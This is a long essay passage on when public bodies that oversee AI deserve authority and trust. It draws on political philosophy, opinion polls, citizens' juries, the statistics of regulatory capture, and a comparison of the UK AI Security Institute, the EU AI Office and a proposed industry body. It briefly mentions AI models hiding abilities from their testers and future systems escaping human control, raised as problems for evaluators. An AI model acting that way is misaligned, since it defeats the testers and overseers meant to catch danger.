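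Experts may still give orders in some cases. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a good answer. His favourite example is a jury. People should respect its verdict, within limits, even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the truth and people with very different views can accept them. A coin flip would be just as fair, but people wouldn't have the same duty to respect its result.

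An AI body could have authority like a jury's if an elected legislature created it and gave it a procedure that both enthusiasts and critics of AI could accept. A company would then have to obey the body's recall order while appealing it, even if the order was mistaken. Expertise in AI alone would not give the body that authority.

Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that forcing people to obey incompetent decision-makers is like forcing them to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon. He would therefore restrict voting to people who can show some political competence, perhaps by passing an exam.

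Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept the principle for officials, to whom Brennan also applies it. The principle requires competence in every important decision, not just on average. A doctor who chooses a drug by asking a witchdoctor wrongs the patient even if the drug happens to be right. Similarly, a minister who clears a model without understanding the test results wrongs the public even if the model turns out to be safe.

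Brennan's principle is a good reason to make ministers listen to an expert AI body, but not to let the body decide, because the principle disqualifies incompetent people without choosing among competent ones. Brennan also concedes that reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line between competence and incompetence, and *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that nobody can identify the politically competent.

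In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey tries to avoid that problem by letting expert institutions give binding orders only in fields such as medicine and climate science, where specialists already have standards for recognising one another. Her argument therefore supports binding orders on protecting models from theft much better than orders based on an estimate of the chance of human extinction, because experts on that subject are hard to identify.

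The philosopher Joseph Raz allows experts more authority. His main test, as Hershovitz (2003) explains in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, is whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following an authority than by deciding for themselves. A doctor treating a patient who knows no medicine passes this test. The doctor may pass it even if the patient is also a doctor and knows slightly more, because illness can cloud the patient's judgement.

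AI companies are often in the position of the sick doctor. A developer's staff usually know more about their model than a regulator does, but they also want to launch it. They already have good reason not to cause a disaster, and a regulator who knows less could still help them act on it. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff adds that this kind of argument fails if obeying the expert brings similar problems. A regulator hoping for a job at the company might be no less biased than the company.

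Raz's test can also justify an authority that has no special knowledge. It matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, but everyone benefits when an authority picks one side for all drivers. If five AI companies would each run longer tests provided the others did, a body that ordered all five to do so would help each of them.

*The Service Conception* describes a further condition, that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. This condition is plausibly met when the question is how to prevent a model's theft. It is much less plausible that it is met when the question is how much danger to accept in return for faster medical research, since people may have good reason to decide that for themselves even if they decide badly. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, thinks Raz's theory can't explain where democratic authority comes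 from.

### Can a diverse group out-reason the experts?

Estlund and Brennan both accept that experts might make better decisions than the public. Landemore (2012) disputes this in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argues that a group's success depends on its members' ability and on their "cognitive diversity", meaning how differently they see a problem and look for solutions. In mathematical models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, diversity matters more than ability when people solve problems together. Landemore illustrates her argument with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts lead the others to notice more and more holes in the case against the defendant.

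Diversity also helps when people only make predictions and someone averages them. Suppose a new model could break into 50 of 100 companies.

| Two people's guesses | Their errors | Average guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 80 | 20 and 30 | 55 | 5 |
| 70 and 80 | 20 and 30 | 75 | 25 |

The individuals are equally bad in both rows, but in the top row their mistakes partly cancel out. Landemore accepts that the benefit disappears when people share a bias, as in the bottom row. She thinks a shared bias is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. It may be more likely with AI than she allows, since many people get their ideas about AI from the same films and headlines.

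The models of group problem-solving also assume that people recognise a better answer once someone suggests it. This is realistic for a software flaw, because anyone can see whether the fix works, but less realistic for judging whether an AI model is hiding an ability from its testers. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* drops the assumption and still finds that diversity favours choosing citizens at random over both elections and rule by the knowledgeable. But it concludes that diversity alone can't prove that democracy is better than every alternative.

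Landemore's argument is a good reason to put people with different experience on a body that governs AI, and to consult the public on broad questions. It gives little support for asking 100 citizens whether a model's instructions for making a virus would work.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls can show whether people believe a body has the right to decide, but not whether it actually has that right. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls this belief "legitimacy" and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee it. Social media companies, for example, gave far more people a way to reach an audience, but much of the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. An AI regulator could similarly run excellent tests and still lose public support.

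Anthropic (2026), the Pew Research Center (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026) surveyed people about different parts of the problem.

| Survey | Sample and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
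| Pew | 5,119 US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | How confident are you in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively? | Not too much or no confidence 67% |
| Annenberg | 1,330 US adult citizens, 17 February to 20 March 2026 | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |

(The questions are paraphrases.) If the Pew and Annenberg samples are representative, at least about a third of Americans want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it will do it well.

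Anthropic announced its poll results alongside its proposals for laws that would require independent testing of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Its interest in the results is a reason to examine which questions it asked, but not to dismiss the answers. The polling company YouGov did the fieldwork, and respondents trusted AI companies least. Even so, fewer than half said they trusted independent experts. Only 29% put independent watchdogs with real power among the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm.

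Trust in "independent experts" may also not carry over to an actual institution. People can imagine whichever experts they like, but a real body has a director, a budget and somebody who appointed its members. Respondents may disagree about what the experts should be independent of, since some distrust companies and others distrust politicians. Many people might view the US government's AI testing centre as they do the rest of the federal government, which only 20% trust.

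The Pew survey shows how much trust can depend on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A body can also lose trust by making unpopular decisions. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments based lockdowns and mandates on scientific advice. Pollsters could improve on this survey by describing a particular AI body, including who appoints and pays its members, and asking people whether they would accept a decision they disliked.

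The public may also want the body to work on other problems. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of respondents worried about losing jobs to AI and 56% about becoming dependent on it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that extinction came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would therefore stop campaigning about extinction and take up causes like opposing data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that whoever organises voters will shape them. Leicht's worry is reasonable, but a legislature could address it by reserving part of the body's budget for rare catastrophes.

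### What people decide after learning more

Most people who answer a poll haven't studied the subject. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people largely by lot, let them question experts over several days and ask them for recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but organisers ask participants the same questions before and after to see whether they change their minds.

In 2019, health researchers and the UK's data-protection regulator held two five-day citizens' juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry. They asked the jurors whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or better at explaining its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, the jurors preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. The regulator used these findings in its 2020 guidance, telling organisations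 that the explanation they owe people depends on the context.

Other exercises have had less effect:

- **People's Panel on AI.** Eleven members of the British public followed events around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. They recommended a global AI body that would include citizens as well as governments, companies and academics. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond.
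- **Meta's Community Forum.** In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants were broadly willing to accept humanlike chatbots if users knew they were talking to AI. Meta chose the subject and could ignore the results.
- **Belgium's citizens' panel.** Sixty people met over three weekends in early 2024 to advise the EU on AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

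The British juries show that ordinary people can make sensible distinctions about AI after a few days of study. But the juries considered familiar uses, and none of these exercises asked participants what chance of catastrophe they would accept from a frontier model, so we still don't know how well people would answer that. The exercises also suggest that timing and a commitment to respond matter more than the number of participants, since the 36 jurors had more visible influence than Meta's 1,500.

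### How patients improved drug trials

AIDS activists began challenging American drug trials in the 1980s without an official invitation. To get clean data, researchers often gave some patients a placebo, barred participants from taking other medicines and excluded people who had already tried certain drugs. But patients who feared they would die shared their pills, secretly took other drugs, or had chemists check whether they were getting the placebo.

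The activists knew about this behaviour because they and their friends were the patients. They also taught themselves virology and statistics, and argued that a trial could not produce reliable results if desperate people would break its rules. Some statisticians, who already favoured trials closer to ordinary medical care, agreed. Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take more of their other medicines. Officials created a "parallel track" that gave some experimental drugs to people who could not join a trial. Activists also won seats on the committees that planned research.

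This improved the science as well as making it fairer. The activists persuaded researchers with facts the researchers lacked, so they were adding to expert knowledge rather than voting on it. But the best-known activists were mostly well-educated white men, who did not speak for every patient. Some who had demanded faster approval later worried that drugs were reaching patients with too little evidence, and in 1994 one group asked the FDA for a larger trial of a new drug before approving it.

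Nurses and others who work with AI could correct the assumptions of a body that governs AI, but their knowledge is less helpful for dangers that nobody has experienced yet, such as losing control of a very capable system.

### Ignorance, bias and delay

Brennan argues that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote rarely changes the result. Suppose a better AI policy is worth $10,000 to a voter who has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election. Learning enough to vote well would gain her a tenth of a cent on average. But if she were on a panel of 101 people, chosen by lot, that set the policy, and the others were each equally likely to vote either way, her vote would decide the result about 8% of the time. Studying would be worth about $800 to her. Such a panel therefore answers much of Brennan's complaint, though it leaves everyone else as uninformed as before.

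A small panel can differ from the public by chance, and most people invited to join one decline. Even if a panel of 100 were random, a view that half the country would hold after the same discussion could easily get 40% to 60% of the votes. A narrow majority on one panel is therefore weak evidence of what the public would want.

Panels also depend on whoever briefs them. Members will probably recommend strict limits if they hear only from researchers who expect a catastrophe, but probably not if they hear only from AI companies. Organisers can let rival experts check the briefing papers and question one another in front of the panel. They could also run two panels with different briefers. If both reach similar conclusions, the briefers probably didn't determine the result. It is harder to stop a government from choosing a harmless question, or from using a panel to make an existing decision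 look popular.

The last difficulty is speed. Ireland's citizens' assembly discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban in May 2018. A frontier company could release several models in that time. But a panel could set a general limit that lasts a year or two instead of judging each model, and a standing panel could meet at short notice if the limit stopped making sense. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament must give reasons when it rejects recommendations from the region's citizens' assemblies.

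### Who sets the limit and who measures the risk

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) recommends using citizens' panels mainly for questions about values and leaving technical questions to experts, though it acknowledges that nobody can separate the two completely. Jeffrey cites a similar division of labor from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, in which citizens choose society's aims and experts choose the means.

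Britain's nuclear safety regulator chose the levels of risk it considered tolerable, but it published them so that anyone could dispute them. The inspector who led a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station had recommended this in 1987. The regulator later set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public, and treated a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

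This kind of limit would be harder to apply to AI. Suppose a panel accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that frontier AI would cause a disaster, and companies released 20 models a year. Split equally, that would allow each model a risk of 1 in 200,000. No evaluator can measure a risk that small, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of 100.

The panel would be more useful if it gave testers answers they could act on. It could say, for example, whether wrongly clearing one dangerous model is worse than wrongly blocking 440 safe ones. In the earlier example, the answer would determine whether each of three reviewers should have a veto or the majority should decide. The panel could also say whether to use the average estimate or the most worrying one when experts disagree.

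The work could then proceed in four steps:

1. Experts publish what they know about the risks, including where they disagree.
2. A citizens' panel hears from rival experts and recommends a limit and a rule for handling uncertainty.
3. Elected legislators adopt the recommendation or explain why they reject it, because voters can remove them but not the panel.
4. Experts test each model against the limit and publish how they treated borderline results, since those choices also involve values.

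Jeffrey's proposal could make the last step less heavy-handed. She thinks binding orders from experts leave people a real say if the orders offer several options. An AI body could tell a company that its model exceeds the limit and let the company choose between removing the dangerous ability, restricting who can use the model, and delaying the release. The body would need to show that each option met the limit.

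Legislators must also be able to take back the power they delegate. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that handing decisions to central banks and regulators works because elected governments can monitor them, judge their performance and end the arrangement. A minister could be allowed to block a model that the experts found to be within the limit, but should need a vote of the legislature to release one they found to be above it.

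## When is trust in an AI oversight body warranted?

A legislature can take back the power it delegates, but its members still have to judge when to do so, and few of them could rerun a test like Zero Energy. Scientists are often in the same position. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics experiment whose report listed 99 authors. The team examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. No single university or laboratory could have done the work, and many of the authors had to believe their colleagues because they would not have known how those colleagues reached a given number in the article.

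Hardwig concludes that everyone depends on other people's knowledge, and that deferring to them is often more rational than thinking for oneself. A patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on them instead. If she checked everything herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. A minister has to depend on somebody to judge AI models, but she can choose whom to depend on and for what.

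Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, is protecting colleagues or has an interest in the result. These faults matter less among specialists, who can test a biased colleague's argument directly. The public can't do that, so it has more reason than other evaluators to worry about an evaluator's conflicts of interest.

### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust everyone else. Governments and companies often say they want to build trust in AI, but she thinks "more trust is not an intelligent aim". People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents who mistakenly feared the MMR vaccine trusted too little.

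Opinion polls are little help in deciding whether to trust a particular AI oversight body. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. A patient can't learn from these figures whether her own doctor is good. Anthropic's poll on independent experts has the same limitation. To judge a particular body, people need evidence of its honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Such evidence is harder to get than poll results, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their faults.

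O'Neill also points out that audits and official reports are meant both to give the people under inspection a reason to behave well and to give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. A system can serve the first purpose and fail at the second. For example, patients sign consent forms they can't understand, which protects the doctor from lawsuits but gives the patient no better reason to trust the treatment. A long technical report on an AI model can also be too hard for outsiders to understand to give them a reason for trust.

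### Believing, following and obeying

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. On Annette Baier's well-known account, to trust people is to make yourself vulnerable to them. How vulnerable you become depends on what you let them do, so a minister needs some evidence to believe an AI oversight body's findings, more to follow its advice, and more still to give it a veto.

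To believe an oversight body's finding, a person needs evidence that the body is competent and honest about the question it investigated. If evaluators report that a model broke into a test network and release the logs, other specialists can look for mistakes. If the finding turns out to be wrong, anyone who believed it can change their mind.

Advice also includes a judgement about which harms and benefits matter most. A recommendation to delay a model for three months depends on how the body weighs a possible attack on a hospital against the late arrival of a useful product. The minister therefore needs evidence that the body weighs harms and benefits roughly as the public would. Without it, she can use the body's factual findings and ignore its advice.

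Anyone who grants an AI oversight body a veto gives up the chance to disagree with its decisions. Before granting one, they need to know how often the body blocks safe models, whether it might use the veto for purposes other than safety, and how quickly somebody could reverse a mistake. The body must also have the right to decide, which even a perfect record of accuracy can't give it.

### Six conditions

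O'Neill's four kinds of evidence cover much of what to check in an AI oversight body, but not everything. A competent and honest evaluator will still reach the wrong answer if a company conceals the facts, so the body also needs access to them. Some trust will be misplaced however careful people are, because "all guarantees are incomplete", according to a lecture on the University of Cambridge's website. The body therefore also needs a way to correct its errors and limits on the damage it can do before they are corrected.

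| Condition | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence at the task | Blind trials in which the body has to spot models with known dangers | Famous staff, or a large number of tests |
| Access to the facts | A legal right to see models and records, and a public list of refusals | A company's promise to cooperate |
| No stake in the answer | Funding that nobody can cut after an unwelcome report | A statement that the body is independent |
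| Published reasons | Reports that include the results that would have changed the conclusion | A pass mark or certificate |
| A way to find and correct errors | A list of past mistakes and what the body changed afterwards | A record with no mistakes in it |
| Limits on power | A law that defines what the body can decide, with a quick appeal | A promise to use the power sparingly |

An oversight body has to be competent at the specific task it is trusted to do, since skill at testing models' hacking abilities may not carry over to judging whether a model would help someone make a biological virus.

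Members of an oversight body can have non-financial interests in what it decides. The AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that AI companies and technically trained researchers benefit when everyone treats AI safety as a technical problem, because that makes their own work the solution. One reader replied that many of these researchers also work on governance. But a body made up only of machine-learning researchers could still prioritise the dangers that machine-learning research can fix, and declarations of shareholdings wouldn't reveal that bias.

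Courts have long checked the decisions of experts who know more than judges do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American judges review the decisions of expert agencies. A judge who can't tell whether an agency was right can still check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, rather than better ones invented afterwards. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. Caputo mainly discusses delegating parts of AI governance to AI systems, but courts developed these rules for human experts, so they apply at least as well to an AI oversight body staffed by people.

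### Two bodies with the same certificate

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a good oversight body blocks 90% of them, along with 10% of the safe ones. The industry then captures the body, which now blocks only 50% of the dangerous models.

| Out of 1,000 models | Before capture | After capture |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Safe models blocked | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
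| Models cleared | 860 | 880 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 5 ÷ 860 = 0.6% | 25 ÷ 880 = 2.8% |

A cleared model now has a 2.8% chance of being dangerous, almost five times the earlier 0.6%, but it carries the same certificate, so people will go on treating the risk as 0.6%. The certificate still has some value, because a model that nobody has checked has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

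Outsiders would struggle to notice the change, because the body clears 88% of models instead of 86%. If companies release 20 models a year, that is one extra model cleared every two or three years. Waiting for accidents is also slow. Even after capture, the body has about a one in three chance of going two years without clearing a dangerous model, and a dangerous model doesn't always cause a disaster.

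Blind trials like those at Houston's crime laboratory are much quicker. If inspectors secretly submitted 20 models with known dangers, the body would have about a 99% chance of catching at least 15 before capture, but only about a 2% chance after it. The trial would have to hide who made each model, since a captured body might be lenient only towards certain companies. This would be hard because there are so few frontier developers that experienced testers may recognise whose model they are using.

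A body's warnings can be worth taking seriously even if it shouldn't have a final veto. With the same figures, the body blocks 140 models before capture, of which 45 are dangerous. Its warning therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%, which is easily enough to justify more tests. But about two-thirds of the models it blocks are safe. If an equally accurate second team, making independent mistakes, heard an appeal for each blocked model, it would release about 86 of the 95 safe ones and four or five of the 45 dangerous ones. As with the three reviewers, whether these appeals are worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do.

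### What transparency can cost

Making a body publish its reasons helps outsiders to catch corruption, but it may also make the experts worse at their jobs. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues as follows:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' real reasons make sense only to other experts.
3. So experts come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
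4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

O'Neill feared in 2002 that experts would make their decisions as before and invent different reasons for the public. Nguyen, developing this criticism, thinks the decisions themselves can change. An evaluator who has tested dozens of models might notice something slightly odd in a new model's answers and suspect that it is hiding an ability. She can't explain this suspicion to a parliamentary committee, so she might make up a more presentable reason for further tests or drop the matter. After a few years she might stop looking for such oddities and care only about the published score.

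Some of Nguyen's examples show how this happens. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer traffickers to convict, and so looked worse. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, judged them for years mainly by how little they spent on running costs. This pushed some charities to employ too few people to do their work well. Similarly, if a parliament judged an AI institute by how many evaluations it completed, the institute would have a reason to run many shallow tests instead of spending five months building one good one.

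These examples are better evidence against crude measures than against publishing reasons in general. Nguyen's argument also depends on experts having good judgement that they can't put into words. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, people who look for software flaws could plausibly have such judgement, but people judging whether a future system would escape human control are much less likely to. Requiring the second group to explain their decisions would therefore probably lose less skill.

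Nguyen accepts that transparency is easier to justify when experts lack part of the expertise a decision needs. One of his cases is software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and experts in machine learning are not experts on fairness. An AI body that sets an acceptable level of risk is in a similar position, so it should explain that choice fully in public. It has a better case for some privacy when its evaluators decide which oddities to investigate.

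### Checking experts without spoiling their judgement

Other experts could reduce this downside by reviewing the evaluators' reasoning in private, since they are more likely than the public to understand why an odd answer matters. But Nguyen points out that the public then has to trust the reviewers. The more the reviewers have in common with the evaluators, the less reassuring their approval is. Including known critics of the body among the reviewers would help, if they get the same access.

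Inspectors can also score an evaluator's results rather than her reasoning, as in a blind trial, by counting how many deliberately planted dangerous models she catches. She doesn't have to explain her suspicions, because good ones will help her catch more of these models. But this method only tests for dangers that somebody already knows how to plant.

A third method, which Nguyen takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, is to trace trust through neighbouring fields, as people can trace it from working reactors back to particle physics. In AI, a hospital can see whether a security company's repairs keep attackers out, and that company's staff can judge the UK institute's hacking tests. No similar chain lets people check estimates of the chance of human extinction.

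The body could also ask for different kinds of reasons at different stages. An experienced evaluator's hunch should be enough to justify another week of testing, because little is lost if the hunch is wrong. To block a model, the body should have to give reasons that a court or a rival team can examine. This would let evaluators use most of their skill in finding problems while protecting companies from orders that nobody can explain.

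### Three bodies compared

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) provides much of the evidence on the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. It rates six ways of governing AI on qualities such as accountability and legitimacy. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the EU ratings predate the enforcement powers that the AI Office gained in August 2026.

The industry's Standards Authority is harder to assess because the plan has lost its government overseer since July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported the original proposal that month, and SiliconANGLE added that Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. The White House was considering a version that would have put the body under the SEC, according to Fortune (2026).

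| Condition | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Partly shown. Staff built Zero Energy, but one of their tests affected a real software project | Unknown. It gained the power to run compulsory tests only in August 2026 | Unknown. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 |
| Access | Weak. Rost notes that companies can stop cooperating at any time | Strong in law. It can demand documents and source code | Unknown. Axios described voluntary access in the July plan |
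| No stake | Partly met. It is a government body, but it needs the companies' goodwill | Partly met. It is a public body, but Rost cites criticism that industry had privileged access when the EU drafted its code of practice | Weak. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, The Straits Times reported |
| Published reasons | Mostly met. Rost credits it with publishing evaluations and its testing software | Unknown. Its possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic had not formally opened by early December | Unknown. It would write reporting rules for companies, which is no promise to publish its own reasons |
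| Correcting errors | Partly met. It published an account of its own testing incident, but Rost finds no effective British system for reporting AI incidents | Partly met. The scientific panel can raise alerts, and EU courts can review fines | Unknown. Fortune described SEC oversight in July, but the September plan had no public overseer |
| Limits on power | Met by default. It can't block a model | Mostly met. The law caps fines, and the Commission decides on recalls | Unknown. Stan noted in September that nobody had set out its enforcement powers |

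The UK institute has done the most to make its findings credible, at least when it reports that a model can do something dangerous. Its findings deserve less confidence when it detects no danger. Rost compares AI testing to international nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without being as skilled as the people who made them. AI evaluators have nothing similar to count when they try to show that a model lacks an ability.

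The institute doesn't yet meet the conditions for a veto. Rost gives it a failing grade for its ability to correct or stop AI systems, because it can't force a company to do anything. The same weakness makes it fairly safe to rely on, since everyone is free to disagree with a mistaken report. If Parliament gave the institute the power to block models, it would also need guaranteed access to them and an outside check on its errors. An easier first step would be to require the institute to tell Parliament whenever a company refuses to provide a model. Rost says nobody currently has to report these refusals.

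The EU AI Office has strong legal powers but little public record of using them. Companies have to obey its lawful orders, but that is no reason to believe its technical findings. It could give people reason to believe them by running blind trials and publishing the results before it first tries to recall a model.

So little about the Standards Authority is settled that trusting it now means trusting Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its planners could change that by guaranteeing the independent board that Hassabis proposed, letting someone else assign the auditors, and accepting a public overseer. For an American body, that overseer would probably have to be the SEC unless Congress passed a new law. Fortune reports that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it.
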